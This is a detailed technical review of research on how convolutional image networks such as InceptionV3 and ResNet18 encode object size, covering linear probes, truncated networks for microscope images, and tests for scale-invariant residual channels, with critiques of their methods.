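The work on InceptionV1 examined single feature channels and their weights. One can also measure how much a whole layer's activity reveals about the size of the object in the image. If the activity shows whether an albatross fills the frame or occupies only a small part of it, the layer retains information about size. *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs* (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to two networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and InceptionV3, a successor of InceptionV1. It reports that information about size peaks well inside the network and disappears only near the output.

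### Predicting size from a layer's activity

The method extends the *linear probe*, a linear classifier that predicts an image's class from the activity of one layer, without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that the classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Graziani and colleagues used a linear formula to predict size instead of class.

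They selected photographs that contain a single object with a box drawn around it: 441 albatrosses, 406 kites (the bird of prey) and 365 racing cars. Their measure of size is the share of the image's area that the box covers:

$$r = \frac{h_b\,w_b}{h_o\,w_o}$$

where $h_b$ and $w_b$ are the height and width of the box, and $h_o$ and $w_o$ those of the image. In their examples $r$ runs from 0.006 to 0.975. They did not resize any objects, so pose, sharpness and background may differ along with size.

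For each layer, they averaged every feature channel over all positions, which gives one number $\phi_i$ per channel. They then fitted the weights $v_i$ in

$$\hat r = v_0 + \sum_i v_i\,\phi_i$$

on 70% of the photographs of a class and predicted $r$ for the rest. The score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (r_j - \hat r_j)^2}{\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average size in the test photographs. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average size every time. A negative score means it does worse than that, usually because it has fitted accidents of the photographs it learned from.

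A network can detect the size of its input image even when the image contains no objects. Graziani and colleagues fed InceptionV3 images of white noise in various sizes. A formula fitted to five of them predicted the width of 20 others almost perfectly from the output of the first Inception module. The prediction failed when they averaged only the units whose receptive fields lie entirely inside the image. The information about size therefore comes from the border, where convolutional layers pad the image with zeros. Border effects make up a larger share of a small image than of a large one. For this reason, they kept the input fixed at 299×299 pixels for the photographs, although resizing whole images would have been simpler.

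### The profile from layer to layer

InceptionV3 has eleven Inception modules, named mixed0 to mixed10. The table gives the average $R^2$ over 25 runs on albatrosses for some of these modules and for the 1,000 class scores that follow. As controls, it also includes a network with random weights and a regression with the sizes shuffled among the photographs.

| Layer | Trained network | Random weights | Shuffled sizes |
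|---|---|---|---|
| mixed0 | −0.72 | −283 | −5.75 |
| mixed2 | −3.12 | −14.4 | −20.6 |
| mixed3 | 0.59 | −0.47 | −1.81 |
| mixed6 | 0.79 | −0.54 | −1.62 |
| mixed8 | 0.84 | −0.06 | −0.98 |
| mixed9 | 0.77 | 0.06 | −0.73 |
| mixed10 | 0.54 | 0.08 | −1.24 |
| Class scores | −0.12 | −0.13 | −3.90 |

The random network scores about zero or less everywhere, so training must produce the readable information about size. Kites and racing cars gave similar profiles, and so did ResNet-50. In an earlier paper, *Interpretable CNN Pruning for Preserving Scale-Covariant Features in Medical Imaging*, the same group (Graziani, Lompech and colleagues, 2020) reported a peak of 0.85 for InceptionV3, averaged over the three classes.

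The peak is in the ninth of InceptionV3's eleven modules and the fifteenth of ResNet-50's sixteen residual blocks, so both papers are misleading when they describe these layers as "central". At InceptionV3's last module, the formula still accounts for about half of the variation in size.

The steepest fall comes after that, when the network turns the channel averages of mixed10 into class scores, each of which is a weighted sum of those averages. The classifier seems to have learned weights that largely cancel out the effect of size, as one would expect if a small albatross and a large one have to get the same label.

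The low scores in the first three modules may have two causes. Graziani and colleagues plausibly attribute them to narrow receptive fields, since a unit that covers only a few feathers receives too little information to determine the bird's size. The results for shuffled sizes suggest that the linear fit is also unstable in these modules. No layer contains information about the shuffled sizes, yet their score is about −20 at mixed2 and never below −1.81 from mixed3 to mixed10. In the first three modules, the fit has 256 to 288 weights, one per channel, and it was learned from about 309 photographs. A linear fit is most unstable when it has nearly as many weights as examples. The jump in the score for the true sizes, from −3.12 at mixed2 to 0.59 at mixed3, therefore probably exaggerates the change inside the network.

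Similarly, a score below zero at the output shows only that a linear formula fitted to a few hundred photographs failed to recover size. The class scores may still contain information about size because, as Graziani and colleagues acknowledge, a linear regression can miss information that a layer contains.

### Do birds and cars share one size code?

The fitted weights define a direction in the space of channel averages along which predicted size increases. If the network has a general code for size, this direction should be much the same for every kind of object. *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs* (Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues, 2020) tested this in mixed8, using the square root of $r$ as the measure of size. It fitted the formula to 220 photographs of albatrosses and applied it to other albatrosses, and to kites and racing cars.

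They used an ordinary regression and a *Lasso* regression, which penalises large weights and so sets most to zero. The last column below gives the angle between the Lasso direction for albatrosses and the Lasso direction for the class in that row. With 1,280 channels, two unrelated directions would be about 90° apart.

| Test photographs | $R^2$, ordinary | $R^2$, Lasso | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
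| Other albatrosses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 46° |
| Kites | 0.67 | 0.75 | 64° |
| Racing cars | 0.09 | 0.56 | 77° |

A Lasso regression fitted only to albatrosses predicted the size of racing cars moderately well. Ordinary regression almost failed on cars, apparently because it relied on many channels specific to albatrosses. The angles between the directions for different classes are large partly because of noise from small samples, since even two sets of albatross photographs gave directions 46° apart. The code for size appears to be partly shared across classes and partly specific to each class.

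Information about size is also concentrated in a small fraction of the channels. The Lasso formula used about 40 of the 1,280. With 70, it predicted albatross sizes about as well as with all of them, but no single channel was enough.

The averaging step, however, can make a channel's average depend on an object's size even when its response at each point does not. For example, if a channel detects feathers, it might respond with 10 wherever there are feathers and 0 elsewhere. The grid in mixed8 has 8×8 cells, so a bird that covers 16 of them produces an average of 2.5, and one that covers 48 produces 7.5.

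Andrearczyk and colleagues recognise this problem, but argue that if covered area were the whole explanation, the formula would not carry over to new classes, because different objects activate different channels. This argument is reasonable but does not account for the background. A large object of any kind leaves less room for sky or blurred surroundings, so a channel that responds to those would help to predict size for several classes. It would help most when the formula is transferred between two kinds of bird that people often photograph against the sky, which is where the transfer was best. Reading the activity at the centre of the object would avoid the problem, but they found this difficult because an object's centre can lie almost anywhere within its box.

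### Cutting off the late layers for medical images

Each pixel in a microscope image taken at a known magnification corresponds to a fixed physical width, unlike in an ordinary photograph, and the size of the cell nuclei helps to identify tumours. Medical researchers still often start from networks trained on ImageNet, because they have too few labelled images to train a large network well. Graziani and colleagues reasoned that tolerance of changes in size is a handicap here, so they removed every layer after the peak in $R^2$, averaged the channels of the last remaining layer and attached a new output unit.

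This removed mixed9 and mixed10 from InceptionV3 and the last residual block from ResNet-50. The researchers trained and tested the shortened networks on 69,019 image patches of breast cancer tissue, taken from 141 slides at seven magnifications between 5× and 40×. They kept all patches from the same slide together in the training, validation or test set.

The networks predicted the average area, in pixels, of the nuclei in a patch. The researchers converted each prediction to the magnification whose average nucleus area in the training data was closest. They scored the results with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Graziani and colleagues later added full networks trained from scratch. All figures are averages over ten runs.

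| Network | Error in nucleus area (pixels) | Kappa for magnification |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3, full, pretrained | 81.9 | 0.435 |
| InceptionV3, full, from scratch | 82.3 | 0.560 |
| InceptionV3, cut after mixed8, pretrained | 54.9 | 0.571 |
| ResNet-50, full, pretrained | 70.1 | 0.610 |
| ResNet-50, full, from scratch | 95.7 | 0.461 |
| ResNet-50, cut after block 15, pretrained | 54.8 | 0.623 |

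Shortening the networks reduced the error in area by 33% for InceptionV3 and 22% for ResNet-50 compared with the full pretrained networks. The results for magnification were weaker. ResNet-50 improved by only 0.013, less than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04), although Graziani and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant. The shortened InceptionV3 was clearly better than the full pretrained version but hardly better than the version trained from scratch.

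### What else disappears with the late layers

Besides removing invariance to size, shortening the networks reduced the number of weights to train by 51% in InceptionV3 and 19% in ResNet-50, and a smaller network may be easier to train on a limited set of slides. The networks trained from scratch do not rule this out, since they were all full-sized. A shortened network trained from scratch would have been a better control.

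Late layers are also the most specialised for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas *Transfusion* (2019) notes that medical tasks often have only about 5 to 14. Several teams have removed late layers for reasons unrelated to size, and found that this does little harm or even helps:

- Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021), in *CheXtransfer*, removed the final block from four pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays. None became significantly less accurate, and ResNet18 shrank by a factor of 4.2. Removing a second block from ResNet18 did reduce its performance significantly.
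- Sharma, Ehsan and colleagues (2021), in *HistoTransfer*, kept the pretrained weights frozen and used them to diagnose disease from tissue slides. Without the last block, ResNet18's score for coeliac disease rose from 0.903 to 0.908, and its score for the spread of breast cancer from 0.765 to 0.785. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one.)
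- Peng, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification*, shortened ResNet-50 and improved the same kind of score from 0.849 to 0.861 for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, and from 0.925 to 0.928 for dividing cells. They credit the low- and mid-level features that remain, such as textures and blobs.

These gains look much smaller than the 33% and 22% reductions in error for nucleus area, which may mean that retaining size matters more when the task is to measure size. But the comparison is rough because the tasks are scored differently. The diagnostic tasks also depend partly on size, since enlarged nuclei can be a sign of cancer.

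A more general explanation may be that late layers discard many kinds of detail that the original classes do not require, including size. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) describes networks whose late layers compress each class into a tight cluster. Linear probes then become less accurate on images from outside the training distribution. Not every pretrained network may behave this way, and *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) set out to test how universal the effect is.

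Fine-tuning further weakens the link to invariance. Judging by the number of weights they report training, Graziani and colleagues adjusted the whole network, not just the new output unit. When Peng and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, the features in its last group of blocks ended up barely more similar to the originals than random features would be. If the same happened with the tissue slides, the late layers of the full network did not simply carry their old invariance into the new task. The full network may instead have been held back by having to relearn those layers in five passes through the data.

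Cutting InceptionV3 at several depths would help to separate these explanations. Mixed6 and mixed9 have nearly the same $R^2$ on albatrosses (0.79 and 0.77), so if retained size information drives the gain, cutting after either should give similar errors. If the gain comes from having fewer weights or less specialised features, cutting after mixed6 should give lower errors, unless it also removes useful features. Graziani and colleagues report only one cut per network.

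Even a clear answer would be about measuring size, which is almost the opposite of scale robustness. Removing late layers also removes the ImageNet classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether the late layers' invariance helps a network recognise both small and large albatrosses. To test this, one could keep the whole network and shift the activity in mixed10 along the direction that encodes size. If the scores for the correct class barely changed, this would be direct evidence that the classifier ignores that direction.

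### How a layer can encode size when some of its channels do not

A layer with an $R^2$ of 0.84 can still contain scale-invariant channels, because the score measures how well the best combination of channels predicts size. For example, a layer might have two channels that respond to snouts. Channel A is scale-invariant and gives 9 for both small and large snouts, while channel B gives 2 for a small snout and 8 for a large one. A regression would put all its weight on B and predict size perfectly. The layer as a whole loses information about size only if no combination of its channels can recover it.

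The Lasso result is consistent with this, since about 40 channels of mixed8 were enough to predict size. The other 1,240 are not necessarily invariant, because the Lasso also drops channels that repeat information found in others. Some of the 40 may be invariant in the relevant sense, like the feather channel whose average grows only because the bird covers more cells.

Longon's claim that some channels in the middle blocks of ResNet18 are scale-invariant is therefore compatible with the finding that intermediate layers encode size, but the regressions cannot confirm it. Identifying such channels requires measuring each one's response to the same feature at different sizes, at the feature's position rather than averaged over the whole image.

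## ResNet18: adding small and large versions of a feature

André Longon tested ResNet18's channels one at a time to find scale-invariant ones. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024) proposes that some channels become scale-invariant by adding a small and a large version of the same feature. A 2025 follow-up, presented at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, changed the tests and added an ablation.

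ResNet18 has eight residual blocks, numbered in pairs from 1.0 and 1.1 to 4.0 and 4.1. Longon compares three stages of each channel in a block. *In* is the input that the residual connection carries past the block's layers. *Pre* is the output of those layers before the addition. *Post* is the result after the addition and the ReLU, so for channel $c$

$$\text{Post}_c = \text{ReLU}(\text{In}_c + \text{Pre}_c)$$

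Channel 29 of In and channel 29 of Pre come from different filters with separately learned weights. The network adds them only because they have the same number, and nothing in the architecture requires them to detect related things. Longon proposes that training has nevertheless made some of these same-numbered pairs detect the same feature at different sizes. The In channel might respond to a thin cylinder and the Pre channel to a thick one, in which case the Post channel responds to both.

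### Why In would have the smaller version

Pre comes after two more 3×3 convolutions than In, so its receptive field is wider. In block 3.1, the calculated width is 147 pixels at In and 211 at Pre. A unit cannot detect a pattern wider than its receptive field, so if one of them detects a larger version of the feature, it is more likely to be Pre.

However, Pre's field is only 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as In's in every block that Longon tested, and most of a unit's input comes from near the centre of its field. The receptive fields therefore make the proposed order plausible, but they do not guarantee that In and Pre prefer different sizes. In block 4.1, both fields are wider than the 224-pixel image, so their widths give no reason to expect a difference in preferred size.

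Blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 also halve the resolution and double the number of channels. In these "downsample" blocks, the previous block's output goes through a 1×1 convolution and a normalisation step to match Pre's shape, and the result is In. In the other blocks, In is the previous block's output.

### Skipping, mixing and overwriting

Longon used feature visualisation to find out what each stage responds to. This method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the activity of a chosen unit. Longon made separate images for In, Pre and Post in every channel, always using the unit at the centre of the grid. We call these preferred images, and write $X_{\text{In}}$ for In's and $X_{\text{Pre}}$ for Pre's.

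The 2024 paper uses them to calculate a *mix ratio*, which compares how strongly Post responds to each:

$$M_c = \frac{\text{Post}_c(X_{\text{In}})}{\text{Post}_c(X_{\text{Pre}})}$$

If Post responds with 10 to In's preferred image and 2 to Pre's, the ratio is 5, and the input's feature has largely skipped the block. If the responses are reversed, the ratio is 0.2, and the block has overwritten the input's feature with its own. A ratio near 1 means Post responds about equally to both images. Longon compares such a channel to an OR gate, which switches on when either input does.

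Overwriting dominates in the three downsample blocks. Blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 have a wider spread of mix ratios. Unlike the other blocks that keep their resolution, block 4.1 has ratios below 0.25 in all of its channels.

Small weights can explain skipping. In blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, channels with higher mix ratios tend to have smaller weights in the block's second convolution and in the normalisation after it. Pre then adds little to the sum, so the input passes through almost unchanged.

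Overwriting is harder to explain. Pre often responds negatively to In's preferred image, which would help to cancel the input's feature, but it does so in many skipping channels too. Longon also found that, across photographs that activate In, Pre's response in block 3.1 tended to fall as In's rose, more strongly in overwriting channels than in skipping ones. Blocks 1.1 and 2.1 did not show this difference between channels.

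A mix ratio near 1 contains no information about size. The ratio would be 1 whether In and Pre detected the same feature at the same size or two unrelated features. Longon therefore combined the ratio with a test that changes the size of the image.

### The doubling test and the ratio test

In the 2025 paper, Longon counts a channel as scale-invariant if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{Pre}_c(X_{\text{In}})\big) < \text{Pre}_c\big(S(X_{\text{In}})\big)$$

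$$\frac{2}{3} < \frac{\text{Post}_c(X_{\text{In}})}{\text{Post}_c(X_{\text{Pre}})} < \frac{3}{2}$$

Here $S$ doubles the size of the pattern by cropping the image to its central 112 pixels and enlarging the crop to 224.

The first condition, the *doubling test*, is that Pre responds more to In's preferred image when the pattern is twice as large. The ReLU on the left sets negative responses to zero, so a rise from −5 to −1 fails the test, because the larger pattern would still inhibit Pre, only less.

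The second condition, the *ratio test*, requires a mix ratio close to 1, meaning that Post's responses to the two preferred images differ by a factor of at most 1.5.

The activations in this table are invented, for a channel that works as Longon proposes.

| Image given to the network | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| In's preferred image (a thin cylinder) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| The same image at double size | 2 | 4 | 6 |
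| Pre's preferred image (a thick cylinder) | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| The same image at half size | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Doubling the thin cylinder raises Pre's response from 1 to 4, so the channel passes the doubling test. Post responds with 7 to the thin cylinder and 8 to the thick one, a ratio of 0.88, which is within the limits.

The 2024 paper had a third condition, a *shrinking test*, which runs the comparison in the other direction:

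$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{In}_c(X_{\text{Pre}})\big) < \text{In}_c\big(S^{-1}(X_{\text{Pre}})\big)$$

$S^{-1}$ shrinks the image to 112 pixels and fills the border around it with mirrored content. In the invented channel, halving the thick cylinder raises In's response from 1 to 3, so the channel passes this test too. In 2025, Longon dropped the shrinking test, which made it easier for a channel to qualify, and gave no reason for the change.

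### Seventy-seven channels

Longon applied the two tests to every block except 1.0, whose input comes from a max-pooling layer that makes the visualisations hard to produce. The widths in the table follow from the receptive field formula, and the counts are Longon's.

| Block | Channels | In's field (pixels) | Pre's field (pixels) | Channels that passed | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
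| 1.1 | 64 | 27 | 43 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 2.0 | 128 | 43 | 67 | 2 | 1.5% |
| 2.1 | 128 | 67 | 99 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.0 | 256 | 99 | 147 | 0 | 0% |
| 3.1 | 256 | 147 | 211 | 46 | 18% |
| 4.0 | 512 | 211 | 307 | 0 | 0% |
| 4.1 | 512 | 307 | 435 | 0 | 0% |

The 2024 paper helps to explain the zeros. When Longon left out the ratio test, a sizeable share of the channels in block 3.0 passed the doubling and shrinking tests. Block 3.0 may therefore contain pairs of small and large features, but its own output mostly overwrites the small ones. Only a few channels in blocks 4.0 and 4.1 passed without the ratio test, so the pairs seem to be scarce there. Longon suggests that this is partly because the receptive fields are about as large as the image, which leaves little room for a larger version of a feature.

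The clearest examples are in block 3.1. Channels 29, 113 and 178 respond to cylinders at different orientations, channel 80 to a spotted texture and channel 215 to a complex curve. In each case, In's preferred image shows what looks like a smaller version of the pattern in Pre's. The 2024 paper also shows straight-edged, right-angled patterns in channel 108 of block 2.1, and small and large black dots in channel 15 of block 2.0. Longon acknowledges that other channels look less convincing, especially those in block 1.1.

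Longon also collected the nine ImageNet validation photographs that most strongly excited the central unit at each stage. In the channels shown, In and Pre shared none of these photographs. Post's nine often included some from In, some from Pre and some new ones.

Longon points out that one would expect this from a channel that responds to one feature at several sizes. A channel that adds two unrelated features would be expected to show the same pattern, because Post is a sum, and a photograph that strongly excites either In or Pre will usually excite Post as well. The lack of overlap between In and Pre is weak evidence too, since each list contains only nine of 50,000 photographs.

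### How unrelated features could pass

A channel passes the doubling test if Pre's response rises at all, even by 1%. Suppose In detects thin cylinders and Pre detects spots. These activations are also invented.

| Image given to the network | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| In's preferred image (a thin cylinder) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| The same image at double size | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Pre's preferred image (spots) | 0 | 8 | 8 |

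Pre's response to the cylinder rises from 1 to 1.1, and the ratio of Post's responses is again 0.88. The channel passes both tests, but its output falls from 7 to 1.1 when the cylinder doubles in size, so it is far from scale-invariant.

The tests miss this because neither measures Post's response to an enlarged image. The doubling test measures only Pre, and the ratio test compares Post's responses to two different images at their original sizes. The most direct check would be to resize one image in small steps and record Post's response at each size.

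The 2024 paper does measure the size of the increases. Longon's score is the increase in the doubling test divided by Pre's response to its own preferred image, plus the equivalent ratio for In in the shrinking test. The first part of this score would be 0.43 for the invented cylinder channel and about 0.01 for the channel that adds cylinders and spots. But Longon used the score only to rank channels that had already passed, although a minimum score would have excluded the weakest cases.

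Pre's response may also rise for a reason unrelated to its preferred size. Optimising an image for a single unit mainly shapes the part of the image inside that unit's receptive field. In block 2.1, In's pattern is therefore about 67 pixels wide, whereas Pre's field is 99 pixels wide and includes a largely unshaped border. Doubling the pattern's size fills Pre's whole field, so Pre could respond more strongly just because its field contains more pattern, even if the pattern is not the right one.

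The shrinking test avoids this problem, which is a good reason to restore it. Pre's preferred image fills In's smaller field before it shrinks, so a rise in In's response must have another cause.

The doubling test can also miss genuine pairs. If the two versions of a feature differ in size by about as much as the receptive fields do, Pre's version is roughly 1.5 times as large as In's. Doubling the image then makes the feature too large for Pre's version, and Pre might respond no more to the doubled image than to the original.

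It is hard to judge whether 18% is a lot, because Longon does not report how many channels would pass by chance. Suppose that Pre's responses to an unrelated image, before and after doubling, were independent random numbers from the same distribution, equally likely to be positive or negative. The response after doubling would be positive half the time. It would also be larger than the earlier response in three quarters of those cases, so Pre would pass the doubling test three times in eight.

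If half the channels in a block passed the ratio test, about 19% would pass both tests by chance, close to Longon's 18%. If only a quarter passed the ratio test, about 9% would pass both. These numbers are only illustrative, and the chance rate is lower when an image and its enlargement produce correlated responses, as they usually will. Even so, many of the channels in Longon's 18% could be false positives.

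One could measure the real chance rate by mismatching the channels, for example by adding channel 29 of In to channel 80 of Pre, and applying both tests to the sum. Block 3.1 alone has 65,280 such pairs, and the test can reuse the images Longon has already made. If only 2% of the mismatched pairs passed, the 18% for matched channels would be strong evidence that training pairs features by size. If 15% passed, chance would account for most of the 18%.

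### Doubts about synthetic images

Both tests also assume that a network processes synthetic images in much the same way as photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to doubt this.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualisations almost at will. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress and switches the unit's behaviour to match. This let them swap the visualisations of the output units, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Nobody has tampered with ResNet18 like this, so the experiment shows only that a unit's visualisation can fail to reflect how it ordinarily behaves.

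Their test of an unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant. They made visualisations for ten output classes and compared each layer's response to them with its response to photographs of the same class. A good visualisation of a cat should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the similarity was about as low as between photographs of different classes, and it rose only in the last third.

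This result may not apply to Longon's images. The test used visualisations of output units, whereas Longon's are of units in intermediate layers, which are fewer steps from the input image. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that other networks may give different results.

Another of their observations applies more directly. Visualisations usually excite a unit much more strongly than photographs do, and this could distort the ratio test. Suppose that Post responds with 30 to both preferred images, which gives a ratio of 1. If the best photographs for In produce a response of 5, and the best photographs for Pre produce 20, the ratio on photographs is 0.25. The channel would look like a mixture in the test and behave like an overwriting channel in practice. (These numbers are invented too.)

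Longon's settings may add to the distortion. The optimisation normally shifts the image randomly by a few pixels at each step, which tends to make the patterns look more natural. Longon reduced or removed these shifts in the earlier blocks because they made it harder to excite the central unit reliably. In blocks 2.1 and 3.1, the images for In seem to have been shifted less than those for Pre. If so, the ratio test in those blocks compares images made under different conditions.

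Geirhos and colleagues also prove that one cannot, in general, predict a unit's response to other images from the image that excites it most. For any prediction rule, there can be a unit with the same preferred image, maximum and minimum for which the rule is wrong by at least half the unit's range on some image. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be more predictable. The doubling test goes a little further than a plain visualisation, since it measures a response to an image that was not optimised for Pre. But one enlarged image per channel is very little evidence about how that channel responds to real objects.

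Visualisations are still informative. Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict which of two photographs would strongly activate a feature channel (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic visualisations and 92% of the time after seeing photographs that activate the channel, compared with 50% for guessing.

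Newer methods try to make the images more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) says that current visualisations often contain repetitive patterns and artefacts, which its method is meant to reduce. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, a 2025 study of ResNet-50, notes that the preferred images of units in standard networks typically contain very fine patterns. The study does not test Longon's mechanism, but fine patterns are a problem for that mechanism because doubling an image makes them coarser, which could change Pre's response even if the visible shape has no effect.

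Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always alongside real images. By that standard, Longon's tests are a reasonable way to find candidate channels.

### Photographs and repeat runs

Longon acknowledges these limits. The 2024 paper says that the criteria, even with the shrinking test, are "certainly insufficient" and probably produce false positives. The 2025 paper adds that the results may vary between runs, because feature visualisation starts from random noise, and that future work should use a wider range of natural images.

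In the 2024 paper's one check with photographs, Longon replaced each synthetic preferred image with the nine validation photographs that most strongly excited the same unit, and used the average response to them in all three tests. Twenty-three channels passed with both the synthetic images and the photographs: one in block 1.1, four in block 2.0, and nine each in blocks 2.1 and 3.1.

These 23 are the best-supported candidates, because they also passed with photographs, which artefacts of the optimisation cannot explain. But the photograph check shares some weaknesses with the original tests. Any increase in the average response counts as a pass, there is no chance rate, and the check does not measure how Post's response changes as a photograph is enlarged.

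The same list also shows how repeatable the results are. The two tests used in 2025 were among the three used in 2024, so all 23 channels that passed in 2024 should have passed again. But nine of them are missing from Longon's 2025 list, including channel 15 of block 2.0, with its small and large black dots, and channel 25 of block 3.1, which the 2024 paper presents as one of its leading examples.

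The most likely cause is new random starting images, though an unreported change in the code is also possible. Either way, about two-fifths of the best-supported channels failed an easier version of the test the second time. A simple improvement would be to run the visualisation ten times per channel and keep only the channels that pass in most runs.

The remaining 14 channels passed both years' tests. Seven are in block 3.1, including the three cylinder channels and the complex curve, but not the spotted texture. The 14 make up less than a fifth of the 77 channels from 2025, but the ablation in the 2025 paper, which found a small additional loss of accuracy on enlarged photographs, removes all the channels that passed in a given block.

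### Evidence from other networks

There seems to be no published replication in another ResNet as of October 2026, although Longon's code is public and looks easy to extend to larger ResNets. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* used a different method to search for varied images that still excite ResNet-50's output units, and some of those images differed in size. This suggests that the output units tolerate some change in size, but it doesn't show whether residual addition is responsible. *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks* (2026) builds scale equivariance into the design of a residual network, so it cannot show whether ordinary training produces pairs like those in ResNet18.

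Longon finds CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual cortex, especially promising. It passes its activity through the same filters several times, and a connection carries earlier activity past them. Longon argues that reusing the filters would let the network detect the same feature at several sizes. But on the second pass the filters receive the outputs of the first pass instead of the original input, so they may respond to something different.

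In ResNet18, the weights could provide better evidence than more visualisations. Longon notes that if In and Pre detect the same feature at two sizes, the connections that build the feature should also be scaled copies of each other. For the cylinder channels, researchers could trace the filters back to earlier layers and check whether Pre combines the same kinds of edges as In, in the same arrangement but spaced further apart. Olah and colleagues found this kind of pattern in InceptionV1's circle detectors. A channel that combines cylinders with spots would not show this pattern, even if it passed both of Longon's tests.

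## Ablating the scale-invariant channels of ResNet18

A channel can respond to a feature at several sizes without being necessary for recognising large objects. Longon therefore followed the 2025 search for scale-invariant channels with an ablation. If ResNet18 uses these channels to recognise enlarged objects, removing them should impair recognition more in enlarged photographs than removing other channels does.

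The experiment covers blocks 2.1 and 3.1, which contain 69 of the 77 channels that passed. Longon overwrote Post at every position in all the selected channels of a block, setting each channel to the average activity of that channel's centre unit. Longon measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs, first without zoom and then after cropping 10% to 50% of the photograph and enlarging the centre to full size. As a control, Longon repeated the test with ten random sets of other channels.

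The score is the accuracy with the selected channels removed, divided by the accuracy with a random set removed, averaged over the ten sets:

$$R(z) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{A_{\text{selected}}(z)}{A_j(z)}$$

Here $z$ is the amount of zoom, and $A_j$ is the accuracy after removing random set $j$. If the two kinds of removal always reduce accuracy by the same fraction, $R$ stays constant. If $R$ falls as the photographs are enlarged, the selected channels have become more important relative to the others.

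$R$ was lower at every zoom than without zoom, in both blocks. Longon calls the effects small and the findings tentative.

Ablating the scale-invariant channels should cause a larger loss on enlarged photographs if many of the other channels stop responding properly when an object grows, because the network then has to rely more on the scale-invariant ones. By the same reasoning, the scale-invariant channels should also matter more when an object shrinks, but Longon tested only enlargement.

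### What the ablation removes

A block passes on only Post, so overwriting a channel there removes it from both the next convolution and the next residual connection. Later layers therefore cannot recover the information from an earlier block. They can only find a substitute in the remaining channels, of which there are 105 in block 2.1 and 210 in block 3.1.

The ablation can change a channel's overall activity, because it sets every position to the centre unit's average. For a normal input, block 2.1 has a 28×28 grid of positions and block 3.1 has a 14×14 grid. Photographers usually put the main object in the middle, so a channel's centre unit may be more active than the units near the edge. If a channel averages 3 at the centre and 1 over the whole grid, the ablation removes its pattern but triples its overall activity. Setting each position to its own average would avoid this. The random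 sets of channels were ablated the same way, so the problem biases the comparison only if the selected channels differ more between centre and edge than the others do.

Setting a unit to its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero, even when the mean is accurate. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, so they used zero in all their ablations. This is surprising, because the usual argument for mean ablation is that zero may be an abnormal value. One possible explanation is that many channels output zero most of the time after a ReLU. If a channel outputs 10 at a tenth of the positions and 0 at the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes, whereas zero is correct at 90% of the positions.

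Repeating Longon's ablation with zeros, and again with a separate mean for each position, would therefore be a useful check. If $R$ fell by similar amounts each time, the choice of constant would not matter much.

### Problems with the random sets

Some channels are important at every size, and Longon tried to prevent this from distorting the comparison with random sets of channels. In block 2.1, Longon accepted a random set only if removing it reduced accuracy on unzoomed photographs more than removing the selected channels did. In block 3.1, removing a random set could leave accuracy up to 1% higher than removing the selected channels did. The looser limit suggests that few random sets in that block were as important for unzoomed photographs as the selected channels.

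The aim is sensible, but screening the sets this way can make $R$ fall even if the selected channels have no special role at larger sizes. (The argument that follows is not Longon's, and its numbers are invented.)

Ablating a random set of channels may greatly impair recognition of unzoomed photographs because the channels are important in general, or because they happen to matter for those particular images at that size. Screening favours sets for which both are true. Only the general importance carries over to zoomed photographs, so the accepted sets will tend to look less harmful there than they did in the screening, through regression to the mean.

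Suppose that accuracy without zoom is 60% after removing the selected channels and averages 59% after removing an accepted random set. With zoom, accuracy is 50% in both cases, because part of the extra damage from removing the random sets was specific to the unzoomed photographs. $R$ then falls from 60/59 = 1.017 to 50/50 = 1.

The result for block 3.1 has a second problem. Because $R$ is a ratio, it falls as accuracy falls, even if the difference in accuracy between the two ablations stays the same. For example, if ablating the selected channels always leaves accuracy one percentage point lower than ablating random sets, $R$ is 60/61 = 0.984 without zoom and 40/41 = 0.976 with strong zoom.

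| Invented case | $R$ without zoom | $R$ with zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets one point worse at first, then equal | 60/59 = 1.017 | 50/50 = 1.000 |
| Random sets always one point better | 60/61 = 0.984 | 40/41 = 0.976 |
| Random sets always one point worse | 60/59 = 1.017 | 40/39 = 1.026 |

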